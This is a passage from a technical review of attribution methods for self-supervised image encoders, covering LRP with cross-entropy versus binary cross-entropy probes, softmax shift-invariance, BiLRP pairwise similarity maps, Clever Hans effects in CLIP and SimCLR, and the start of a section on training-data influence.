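The largest differences appeared with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. At a linear probe, feature $i$ of the embedding receives $w_{c,i}h_i$, its weight for class $c$ times its value. LRP then divides these amounts among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels, so a misleading split at the probe affects the whole map.

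To score the maps, the researchers used the grid pointing game. A program tiles pictures of different classes into one large image and requests a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's picture:

$$G_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{cell }c}\max(a_i,0)}{\sum_{i}\max(a_i,0)} .$$

A map spread evenly over the image would score 25% with four pictures and 11% with nine. In the ordinary pointing game, a map can score well by highlighting any prominent object, but here every cell contains one, so only a map that is specific to the class can score high. The table gives the LRP scores for the convolutional encoders.

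| Encoder | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 40 |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | 32 |
| Supervised | 9% | 32% | 23 |

Nearly half of DINO's positive attribution fell on the wrong pictures with the first probe, compared with 8% with the second. Someone who saw only the first probe's maps might have concluded that DINO's features were poorly localised or that LRP didn't work on self-supervised encoders.

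Binary cross-entropy also helped with vision transformers, although how much depended on the encoder. With Grad-CAM and with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, the binary cross-entropy probe was not always better. For Input×Gradient, this may be because noise in the pixel gradients of deep networks can hide an improvement in the last layer.

Gairola and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with small multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), and report that these extract class-specific features better. A linear probe can only add up features, so a feature shared by several classes contributes to all their scores. An MLP can first combine features into something more specific. The versions that improved explanations used B-cos layers, in which each unit multiplies its weighted sum by a factor that shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. For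 any one image, a network of these layers reduces to a single linear map, which gives an exact breakdown of the class score.

A deeper probe also does more of the computation behind the classification. If an MLP builds a "zebra" feature from parts that the encoder supplies separately, a sharp zebra map shows that those parts are present, but not that the encoder had already combined them.

### Why the same prediction can have different maps

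The explanation that Gairola and colleagues give for the effect of the loss is a property of softmax. Suppose we add the same vector $u$ to the weights of every class. Each class score then rises by the same amount, $u\cdot h$, and this cancels out:

$$\frac{\exp(s_c+u\cdot h)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k+u\cdot h)}=\frac{e^{u\cdot h}\exp(s_c)}{e^{u\cdot h}\sum_k\exp(s_k)}=p_c .$$

The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same for every possible image. But the attribution of feature $i$ changes from $w_{c,i}h_i$ to $(w_{c,i}+u_i)h_i$.

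Suppose an embedding has an object feature with value 3 and a background feature with value 2. Class 1 has weights $(1,0)$ and class 2 has weights $(0,1)$, so their scores are 3 and 2, and the probability of class 1 is 0.73. All of class 1's score comes from the object. Adding $(0,2)$ to both weight vectors changes them to $(1,2)$ and $(0,3)$ and raises the scores to 7 and 6. The probability is still 0.73, but class 1's score now consists of 3 from the object and 4 from the background, so the object's share has fallen from 100% to 43%.

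If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 for both probes, but the binary cross-entropy loss rises from 2.18 with the original weights to 6.00 after the change. It rises because the changed probe gives the wrong class a score of 6, which binary cross-entropy penalizes as a confident error.

This problem affects supervised classifiers as much as probes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. It concludes that a single class's score and gradient are meaningless on their own. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) makes the same point about class activation maps, which multiply each channel of the last convolutional layer by the class's weight for that channel. It adds that a shift can also reverse signs.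 For example, if a class has a weight of −1 for a feature, adding 2 to every class's weight for that feature makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

The grid pointing game is very sensitive to this. A ResNet averages its last layer over all positions, so the embedding of a grid is roughly the average of the embeddings $h_j$ of its pictures, and picture $j$ contributes to the score for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot h_j$. Suppose the correct picture contributes 6 and the other three contribute 1, 0 and −1. The grid pointing score is the correct picture's share of the positive contributions, which is 6/7, or 86%. If a shared vector adds 4 to each contribution, they become 10, 5, 4 and 3, and the grid pointing score drops to 10/22, or 45%.

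### Is the shift the whole cause?

The algebra shows that cross-entropy permits misleading maps, but not that training produces them. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c-1)h$ for the correct class and $p_c h$ for the others. Because the probabilities sum to one, these gradients sum to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay, which is often added to pull weights towards zero, shrinks it. A large shared vector would have to come from the initial weights or from an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately.

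Even when the average weight vector is zero, a class score only compares that class with the others. Dogs look more like cats than like lorries or teapots, so a dog picture may raise the "cat" score above the average for 1,000 classes. As a comparison this is correct, but in a grid it puts positive attribution for "cat" on the dog. Binary cross-entropy discourages this, because training on the dog picture pushes the "cat" score below zero. (It doesn't rule it out, since a negative constant $b_c$ can cancel a positive contribution from the features.)

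One could separate these two causes by subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector in a trained cross-entropy probe and drawing the maps again. The subtraction would not change the probe's predictions. If the grid score rose to the level of the binary cross-entropy probe, the arbitrary shift would explain the gain. If the score hardly moved, the second cause would be more likely.

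Binary cross-entropy also has a built-in advantage in the grid game because it trains the model to lower a class's score on every picture of another class, and such pictures fill the remaining cells. A higher grid score is therefore evidence of class-specificity rather than faithfulness.

### Removing the shift from an existing classifier

If a classifier already has a softmax, one can explain the difference between two class scores. In the two-feature example, class 1's weights minus class 2's are $(1,-1)$ both before and after the change, so the attributions stay at 3 for the object and −2 for the background. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) builds maps called ContrastiveCAMs this way. The paper's goal was to train networks to ignore an object's surroundings by penalising attribution outside the object. If the maps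 explained single class scores, a network could satisfy the penalty by shifting all the scores together without changing any prediction.

A difference map explains something narrower, such as why the network scores "zebra" higher than "horse". Someone has to choose the second class, just as someone has to choose the foil in COCOA.

Another option is to explain the softmax probability, whose gradient is

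$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h}=p_c\Big(w_c-\sum_k p_k w_k\Big).$$

Any vector added to every class's weights cancels here too. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) used this gradient as the starting point for LRP, so the target class $t$ starts with $p_t(1-p_t)$ and every other class $n$ starts with $-p_t p_n$. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat, a map for "dog" therefore subtracts evidence for "cat" more strongly than evidence for classes the network considers unlikely. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) reimplemented a related method with some corrections and extended it to vision transformers with good results. Some attribution methods needed changes first, such as removing a step that discards negative values.

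The softmax gradient becomes very small when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, because $p_t(1-p_t)$ approaches zero. Rescaling the map corrects its magnitude, but the second-most-likely class then largely determines what the map shows.

*Beyond Softmax* keeps the trained softmax classifier to choose the class and adds a second output layer with sigmoid units, which supplies the weights for the map. This is close to the binary cross-entropy probe, except that the prediction and its explanation come from different sets of weights. A frozen contrastive encoder has no existing classifier to preserve, so training the probe with binary cross-entropy is simpler.

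### Does pre-training matter less than the probe?

Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the classification head is trained matters more than how the encoder is pre-trained, but their LRP scores support this for only some encoders. Among MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO, the choice of loss accounts for about 79% of the variance in the six scores and the choice of encoder for 14%. When CLIP and the supervised encoder are included, the encoder accounts for 63% and the loss for 35%.

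With binary cross-entropy probes, the better kind, scores still range from 32% for the supervised encoder to 92% for DINO. This 60-point gap is larger than the gain from changing the loss on any encoder. The three augmentation-based encoders scored within four points of each other with cross-entropy probes but 26 points apart with binary cross-entropy, so cross-entropy probes seem to have hidden real differences between them. In one of the vision transformer comparisons, the supervised encoder and DINO also differed by more than the two losses did.

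Even BYOL with a cross-entropy probe, at 48%, scored higher than the supervised encoder with binary cross-entropy. By this measure, LRP through a probe transfers to augmentation-based encoders and works better on them than on the supervised encoder, which is surprising because LRP was developed on supervised networks.

However, the supervised encoder's 9% is about what an evenly spread map would score on a grid of nine pictures. LRP may have failed on this network, which would make any alternative look good by comparison. LRP also needs different rules for different kinds of layers, and a rule that works well for one set of weights may work badly for another. The encoders also differ in more than their use of labels, since they were trained with different augmentations and for different lengths of time, and CLIP learned from different data. Still, the choice of probe or pre-training can change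 the score by tens of points, so researchers have to control both.

### Pictures in which MoCo looks distracted

Some older papers judged contrastive encoders by looking at Grad-CAM maps. In *Beyond Instance Discrimination*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) show that a supervised network's maps covered the object or its distinctive parts, while MoCo v2's maps were "more distracted" and sometimes covered the background. They attribute this to the training objective, because learning to tell individual photographs apart favours features specific to each photograph, which may include the scenery. Their own method, ReCo, produced maps closer to the supervised ones.

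The explanation is plausible, but the pictures can't confirm it. Grad-CAM needs a class score, and Zhang and colleagues do not state which head supplied it for MoCo or which class they chose. With a linear head on averaged features, the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_l w_{c,l}A_l\Big),$$

where $A_l$ is the grid of activations in channel $l$. Adding $u$ to the weights of every class adds $\sum_l u_lA_l$ to every map before the negative values are removed. If the channels in $u$ respond to grass and sky, all the maps spread into the background while every prediction remains the same. A supervised network learns its head together with its encoder, whereas a head for MoCo comes later and may have a different loss, optimiser and starting point. The "distraction" could come from either part.

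In *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning via Residual Momentum* (2022), Pham, Niu and colleagues make a similar comparison between MoCo v3 and their own variant, Res-MoCo. For a photograph of a dog, the MoCo v3 map covered the dog and some irrelevant areas, while the Res-MoCo map covered only the dog's face. They call the Res-MoCo map more accurate. But a map of only the face would be inaccurate if the encoder also used the dog's legs and coat, and Zhang and colleagues treated coverage of the entire object as a strength of the supervised network's maps. Without a score defined in advance, a reader can find a reason to prefer almost any map that highlights only parts of the animal.

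Neither paper gives scores for its maps, so we can't tell how typical the pictures are. Karjauv and Albayrak's class-free maps, which don't use a head, found objects slightly more often with SimCLR than with a supervised ResNet-50. That makes it risky to infer a general weakness of contrastive encoders from a few heat maps, though it doesn't refute the claim about MoCo, which is a different encoder.

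A better comparison would train identical binary cross-entropy probes on a supervised encoder and on MoCo, then mask the background in many photographs. If MoCo's class scores fell more, that would show that its probe depends more on the background and that its broader map is faithful.

### Changing the loss but keeping the labels

Supervised and contrastive training usually differ in both their use of labels and the form of their loss. Supervised contrastive learning helps to separate the effects of these differences because it uses labels with a loss much like SimCLR's. It counts every photograph with the same label as a positive, so the network learns similar representations for all photographs of dogs, rather than only for two copies of one photograph.

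In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) compared supervised contrastive loss with cross-entropy. They also tested triplet loss, which trains a network to place a photograph closer to one of the same class than to one of another class, by a set margin. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-S50, which has 66,865 photographs in 50 classes, with object outlines. They used five random seeds for each loss. After contrastive training, they trained a linear probe for 100 epochs. The table gives their results for Grad-CAM maps of the predicted class.

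| Measure | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel flipping, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Pixel flipping, ImageNet-S50 (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Stability under noise, ImageNet-S50 (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of maps for two classes, ImageNet-S50 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Pointing game, ImageNet-S50 (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

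Like the deletion score used to test COCOA, pixel flipping removes the highest-ranked pixels first and gives a low score if the prediction collapses early. (The paper's formula instead measures the drop in the prediction, so a high score would be better, but the description in the text fits the table.) Supervised contrastive networks scored lowest on both datasets, and Arrighi and colleagues conclude that these networks' explanations are more faithful.

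A low score can also mean that the network reacts strongly to any missing pixels. Removing pixels in a random order would reveal this, but the results don't include that baseline. The scores for Eigen-CAM provide some evidence of this problem. Eigen-CAM takes the main pattern in the last layer's activations and ignores the class, yet its pixel-flipping score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.36 to 0.26, almost exactly as much as Grad-CAM's. This improvement must therefore come from a change in the activations or in the network's response to masking, not from a better account of the class score. Arrighi and colleagues caution that maps of cross-entropy networks may not be less faithful, and that pixel flipping may just be more reliable on networks that cope better with altered images.

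The networks differed in more than their loss. On both datasets, only the contrastive recipe included strong colour changes and random conversion to greyscale. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training lasted 500 epochs and cross-entropy training lasted 200. On ImageNet-S50, the optimisers differed, and accuracy was 89.2% with cross-entropy, 85.9% with the supervised contrastive loss and 82.6% with triplet loss.

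In the pointing game, the triplet network's maps were probably worse at finding objects than the cross-entropy network's, while the supervised contrastive network's maps were as good as the cross-entropy network's. Arrighi and colleagues consider the results too noisy to interpret because the standard deviations are between 0.36 and 0.49. But we should expect such values from any measure that is either 0 or 1 for each image. For example, a success rate of 0.84 always gives a standard deviation of 0.37. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller. With only 100 test images, the gap between cross-entropy and triplet loss would be nearly three standard errors.

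This tie means that, when labels are available, a contrastive loss doesn't by itself stop Grad-CAM from finding objects through a linear head. If Grad-CAM does worse on MoCo, the more likely causes are the missing labels, the augmentations or the head. On ImageNet-S50, the supervised contrastive network was clearly worse only on class-specificity, since its maps for the predicted class and for a random other class were more alike. All the heads used a softmax, so shift-invariance alone can't explain the difference, but binary cross-entropy heads might still reduce it.

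### What the probe does not read

Even if the probe is good and the map is faithful, the map explains only the features that the probe uses. The score $w_c\cdot h$ stays the same if the embedding moves at right angles to $w_c$. A linear probe with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 scores from the 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 embedding, so the embedding can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any class score.

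Suppose an embedding has the values $(3,2,5)$ for a dog, the sand around it and the rotation of the picture, and the probe's weights for "dog" are $(1,0,0)$. The map will highlight only the dog, but the dog feature accounts for just 9 of the 38 units of the embedding's squared length. A search engine that compares embeddings by cosine similarity would match this photograph mostly with others that have the same rotation, and the map would not show this. Real encoders do keep such information. SimCLR embeddings contain a good deal of information about rotation, although it is of little use for classifying dogs and cats.

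A probe can also give a large weight to a feature that has only a small value in the embedding. A coordinate with a value of 0.01 and a weight of 300 contributes as much to the class score as the dog feature above. Masking the pixels that produce it would change the prediction but hardly move the embedding. Researchers can detect either mismatch by masking the same pixels and measuring both the change in the class score and the latent shift.

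The explanation also depends on the probe's labels. A probe for dog breeds and a probe for indoor and outdoor scenes will produce different maps for the same photograph and encoder, and both can be correct. If engineers intend to use the encoder with one of these probes, a map of that probe's class score is the right explanation. For search or clustering, a similarity target is a better choice because a class map covers only the part of the embedding relevant to the probe's labels.

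## How can the similarity of two images be explained?

Search engines and duplicate detectors compare an encoder's embeddings, as does contrastive training. For these uses, the number to explain is the similarity of two images, $f(x)\cdot f(x')$. One could hold the second image's embedding fixed and make an ordinary attribution map for the first image, much as COCOA does with a set of images.

That map depends on the second image but doesn't show how. In a photograph of an angler holding a salmon, the angler's face may matter most when we compare the photograph with a portrait, and the salmon when we compare it with a picture of an aquarium. If both images show an angler with a fish, separate maps might highlight the person and the fish in each, but we couldn't tell whether the similarity comes from the two people or the two fish. A pairwise explanation instead scores every pair of regions,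 one from each image.

### Propagating relevance through both images

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP, which extends LRP to pairs of images. The program first runs the encoder on both images. For each coordinate $k$ of the embedding, it uses LRP to divide the coordinate's value among the regions of the first image, so that region $i$ receives $R_{ik}$. It does the same for the second image, where region $j$ receives $R'_{jk}$. The score of a pair of regions is the product of the two shares, summed over all coordinates:

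$$R_{ij}=\sum_k R_{ik}\,R'_{jk}.$$

Suppose an encoder has two coordinates, and two photographs each contain a person and a fish. The first photograph's embedding is $(4,1)$, to which the person contributes $(3,0)$ and the fish $(1,1)$. The second's is $(3,2)$, to which the person contributes $(2,0)$ and the fish $(1,2)$. The score for the two people is $3\times2+0\times0=6$. The full set of scores is:

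| | Person in second photograph | Fish in second photograph |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person in first photograph | 6 | 3 |
| Fish in first photograph | 2 | 3 |

The scores add up to 14, the inner product of the embeddings ($4\times3+1\times2$). The person in the first photograph and the fish in the second get a score of 3 because both raise the first coordinate. A high score therefore means that two regions push the embeddings in a common direction, even if the regions look unalike to people.

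Adding up each row gives 9 for the first photograph's person and 5 for its fish. A single map with the second embedding held fixed would give these same scores. The columns add up to 8 and 6. A table with rows $(4,5)$ and $(4,1)$ has the same row and column totals, but in that table the first photograph's person matches the second photograph's fish more strongly than the second photograph's person. Two separate maps, one for each photograph, therefore can't distinguish the two tables.

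Eberle and colleagues derived the method from a rule that passes relevance from pairs of units in one layer to pairs in the layer below. Storing every pair would be impossible for a large network, but they proved that multiplying the results of separate LRP runs gives identical scores. They also proved that the scores add up to the similarity in ReLU networks without additive constants. A ResNet-50 has such constants in its normalisation layers, so its scores may not add up exactly to the similarity.

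### Does BiLRP find the right pairs?

To test BiLRP against known answers, Eberle and colleagues wrote a function that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits and trained a small network to reproduce it almost perfectly. A correct explanation should connect the matching digits. Multiplying gradients by inputs on both sides came close but wrongly gave some negative scores. BiLRP did better, with the best results at $\gamma = 0.09$, a setting that gives positive weights in the network slightly more influence. Photographs have no known correct explanation to tune $\gamma$ against, and a contrastive encoder may need a different value from a classifier.

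Their examples with photographs all come from VGG-16, a supervised network. In one pair, they expected the two large animals to match, but the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of one picture. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable part of the similarity between nearby frames came from the corner flag, which doesn't move. The high similarity could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network recognises a player in different positions. The same mistake is possible with two augmented copies of a photograph, whose similarity may depend on a detail that the augmentation barely changed.

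### Two maps instead of a table

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) introduces three less compute-intensive methods for contrastive encoders. Each method uses both images but produces a separate heat map for each, so it doesn't show which regions of one image match which regions of the other.

Pairwise Occlusion covers random rectangles in both images at once, because when only one image is covered, the surroundings of the hidden region may be enough to keep the similarity high. Interaction-CAM adapts Grad-CAM by giving more weight to channels that are active in both images and whose gradients in the two images agree. Averaged Transforms applies an augmentation at gradually increasing strengths and averages the gradient of the similarity over these steps, because a single strength can give a misleading map.

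Sammani and colleagues also adapted the insertion and deletion scores used for classifiers. The conditional version removes or restores pixels in one image while the other stays intact, and records the similarity. The simultaneous version alters both images together. The researchers rejected scores that compare maps with outlines of objects, because a similarity need not depend on a whole object.

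The simultaneous deletion score is flawed because removing every pixel from both images leaves two identical blank images, whose cosine similarity is 1. Deleting the right pixels can therefore raise the similarity. A good map should score much lower on deletion than on insertion, but Averaged Transforms on SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, had simultaneous scores of 0.915 for deletion and 0.901 for insertion. Its conditional scores were 0.075 for deletion and 0.680 for insertion.

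The table gives conditional scores from tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. "Guided" means the program discards negative gradients at each ReLU as it backpropagates to the pixels.

| Method | SimCLRv2: insertion | deletion | Barlow Twins: insertion | deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Covering one image | 0.611 | 0.217 | 0.540 | 0.180 |
| Pairwise Occlusion | 0.602 | 0.278 | 0.537 | 0.188 |
| Grad-CAM on the similarity | 0.623 | 0.236 | 0.571 | 0.180 |
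| Interaction-CAM (max pooling) | 0.627 | 0.228 | 0.577 | 0.171 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.558 | 0.102 | 0.495 | 0.119 |
| Input×Gradient, guided | 0.678 | 0.075 | 0.703 | 0.069 |
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.680 | 0.075 | 0.705 | 0.070 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. By these measures, the additions made to handle image pairs had little effect. Guided gradients account for nearly all the advantage of Averaged Transforms over plain Input×Gradient, and Interaction-CAM is only slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. Pairwise Occlusion did worse than covering one image at a time. Sammani and colleagues explain that Pairwise Occlusion gives all the pixels in a rectangle the same score, which is a disadvantage in a test that ranks single pixels.

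Speed may be a better reason to choose Interaction-CAM, which took less than 0.1 seconds per pair, while covering one image took about one second. The experiments also included SimSiam and MoCo v3 but no supervised network, so they can't show whether any of these methods is less faithful on contrastive encoders than on classifiers.

Sammani and colleagues also inspected maps for 50 pairs of different objects with a common texture, and judged that texture explained the similarity in 64% of them. One pair was a tiger and a tabby cat, which matched on their stripes. Since they picked the pairs for their shared texture, this percentage is weak evidence of how often SimCLRv2 relies on texture in general.

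### Interaction methods tested on CLIP

Most newer work on pairwise explanations concerns images and captions. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, keep the structure of BiLRP but replace LRP with integrated gradients. If $J_{ki}$ is the average gradient of coordinate $k$ with respect to input $i$ on the path from a baseline $r$ to the image, the score of a pair is

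$$A_{ij}=(x_i-r_i)\Big(\sum_k J_{ki}J'_{kj}\Big)(x'_j-r'_j).$$

The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes the same parallel between the two methods. Integrated gradients requires no layer-specific rules, so this version works on any differentiable encoder.

Moeller and colleagues treat the sum of the scores as approximately equal to the similarity, on the assumption that the baselines carry no information and have almost no similarity to anything. This can be reasonable for a black image and an empty caption, but it fails for two images that share a baseline. The exact sum is then

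$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=\big(f(x)-f(r)\big)\cdot\big(f(x')-f(r)\big).$$

Suppose two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.3 each to a black image. The black image's similarity to itself is 1, so the scores add up to $0.8-0.3-0.3+1=1.2$. They explain how similarly the two photographs differ from a black image. That is sensible to explain, but a search engine uses the photographs' similarity to each other, which is 0.8.

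Moeller and colleagues tested their method on OpenAI's CLIP by removing image patches, highest-scoring first, and measuring the area under the curve of image-caption similarity, where lower is better. Their method scored 16.3, a random order 20.5, and Interaction-CAM 21.0. Interaction-CAM was therefore no better than chance at finding the patches that mattered for the caption, although it had done reasonably well on pairs of images with SimCLRv2. The maps start from a late transformer layer, where each patch already contains information from other patches, so a high score doesn't strictly belong to the pixels at that position. Moeller and colleagues also applied their method to pairs of images, but only as illustrations.

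*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) introduced FIxLIP, which uses masks instead of gradients. The program hides random sets of image patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\text{similarity}\approx e_0+\sum_{i}e_i+\sum_{i<j}e_{ij},$$

where the sums include only visible patches and words. Unlike BiLRP, FIxLIP also scores pairs within one input, such as two patches that matter only together. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies it to a medical version of CLIP. Nothing in the formula requires a caption, so one could fit it to two photographs and a SimCLR encoder. With 49 patches in each, there would be 4,753 pairs to estimate. The published evidence for both methods comes from encoders trained with text, and it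 would be a mistake to assume that they work equally well on encoders trained with augmentations.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where an encoder rightly gives two images similar embeddings, but for a reason unrelated to the task. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

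The preprint describes BiLRP maps for four ResNet-50 encoders: SimCLR, Barlow Twins, CLIP and a supervised one. For two photographs of garbage trucks, the similarity under CLIP came from a text logo in the lower left corner. Under SimCLR and Barlow Twins, it came from the trucks. For photographs of people holding fish, the similarity under all three encoders trained without class labels came mainly from the people. CLIP responded to faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to bodies. The supervised encoder responded more to the fish.

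Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck and sixteen of fish. They tested the truck probes again after adding a logo to every picture. For the fish, they used a detector to separate photographs with and without people, and reweighted the photographs with people so that a few classes didn't dominate. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

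| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck experiment is convincing because it changed only the logo. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while the other encoders lost at most 0.6. Of CLIP's remaining errors, 55.1% were trucks that the probe mistook for garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for each of the other encoders. Removing the five channels in an early layer that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy with the logo back up to 85.0%. BiLRP had correctly indicated which of the four encoders would have a problem, and this is some of the best evidence that its maps are useful for encoders trained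 without labels.

Text also misled PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images. BiLRP traced the similarity of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients to written annotations on the scans. A linear classifier on these embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, but in the more varied of the two data sources it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative scans (10 of 25). *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) found a similar tendency in CLIP without attribution maps, by looking for image pairs with similar embeddings in CLIP but not in DINO. CLIP grouped pictures by the type of object or by the text in them, while DINO was more sensitive to colour.

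The evidence about people and fish is weaker. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on the photographs with people and SimCLR lost 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the supervised encoder. But SimCLR did just as badly on photographs without people. The detector splits the photographs into two groups, so without reweighting, the overall accuracy would have to lie between the accuracies of the two groups. In the table it is higher than both for every encoder, so some of the drop must come from the change in the mix of classes. The weights of the photographs with people also add up to at most 160. In a simple random sample of that size, an accuracy of 78.6% would have a standard error of about three points.

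The evidence for this explanation is stronger for Barlow Twins, whose accuracy was 5.5 points lower on photographs with people than on those without, while the supervised encoder's was 2.3 points higher. The types of error also fit the explanation. On photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were misclassifications into the six classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder.

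Kauffmann and colleagues describe the fish features as suppressed. The features are still present, because SimCLR's probe correctly identified 78.4% of the fish in photographs without people, where guessing among sixteen classes would be right about 6% of the time. A probe can find the fish by giving large weights to small features, even when the inner product depends mostly on people. Matching two photographs because both show an angler is not obviously a mistake, but it becomes one when someone uses the similarity to sort fish by species, which SimCLR was not trained to do.

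### Is cropping the cause?

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the focus on people to random cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to appear in both crops, so an encoder can ignore the fish and match the crops by recognising the person. The logo results fit this account, since one of the two crops will often miss a corner.

The experiment doesn't isolate cropping, however. SimCLR and Barlow Twins also differ from the supervised encoder in their loss, use of labels and other augmentations. Supervised training on ImageNet usually includes random crops too, so cropping could explain the difference only in combination with a loss that rewards matching the crops. CLIP also focused on people, but the preprint attributes this instead to faces helping to match photographs with captions. Another possible explanation is that people take up more of the picture than the fish they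 are holding.

To test this explanation, one could train several SimCLR encoders that differ only in crop size and measure how much of the similarity comes from people. If cropping is the cause, that share should change with crop size. Moving the truck logo from the corner to the centre would be an easier but less informative test, because an encoder already trained to ignore small text might ignore it anywhere.

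### The cost of pairwise maps

BiLRP needs one LRP run for each embedding coordinate of each image, or 4,096 runs for two ResNet-50 embeddings. To save time with VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues randomly projected the features onto 100 dimensions, which requires only 200 runs. The projection introduces an error in the similarity, which for a standard Gaussian projection would typically be 10 to 14% of the product of the two embeddings' lengths. In a large collection, one can also store each image's LRP results and reuse them across comparisons, because they don't depend on the other image.

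The size of the result is a harder problem, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. Combining pixels into blocks of 8 by 8 still leaves about 615,000 pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues draw lines between matching patches and leave out scores close to zero. This makes the picture readable but can hide a large part of the explanation. If 600,000 hidden pairs have an average score of 0.00001, they contribute 6 to the similarity, which could be more than all the visible lines together.

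Moeller and colleagues let the user select a region in one image and see a heat map of its matches in the other. This works well for a specific question, but the user has to know which region to select. If object outlines are available, researchers could instead add up all the scores between people, between fish, and between people and fish. This would reduce the scores for each image pair to a table like the one at the start of this section. Researchers could then average these tables over thousands of pairs instead of judging a few heat maps.

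Masking offers a direct check on any entry in such a table. If $x_{-i}$ is the first image without region $i$ and $x'_{-j}$ is the second without region $j$, the joint effect of the two regions is

$$\big(f(x)-f(x_{-i})\big)\cdot\big(f(x')-f(x'_{-j})\big).$$

This takes four runs of the encoder. In the two-coordinate example, if removing a region subtracts its contribution, removing the people changes the embeddings by $(3,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The dot product of these changes is 6, the same as the people's BiLRP score. Real encoders aren't additive, and a masked image may look unlike anything in the training data, so we shouldn't expect exact agreement. But if BiLRP gives two anglers a much higher score than their fish, masking the anglers should have a much larger joint effect than masking the fish.

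## Which training images account for an embedding?

An attribution map traces an embedding to parts of the image that produced it. The embedding also depends on the encoder's weights, which were learned from training images, so we can ask which of those images led the encoder to embed a new photograph as it does. If a search engine keeps matching photographs because they show anglers, its engineers may want to find and replace the training images responsible.

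Loss-based methods estimate what would change after removing a training image and retraining the network. Representation-based methods find training images whose embeddings are similar to the new image's. Both work on a classifier, but only representation-based methods work unchanged on a contrastive encoder. The training images they find may not have influenced the new image's embedding.

### Estimating the effect of removing an image

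Suppose training on $N$ examples produces the weights $\theta_*$, and training without example $z^n$ would produce $\theta^{-n}$. Influence functions approximate the resulting change in the loss on a test example $z$:

$$L(z,\theta^{-n})-L(z,\theta_*)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z^n,\theta_*).$$

The last gradient measures how the training example's loss changes with the weights. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts that gradient into a change in the weights. The first gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the test loss. A positive result means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example helped.

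TracIn avoids $H$, which is enormous for a deep network. It uses weights $\theta_t$ saved at several points during training and adds up $\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z^n,\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The sum is large if training on one example tends to reduce the loss on the other.

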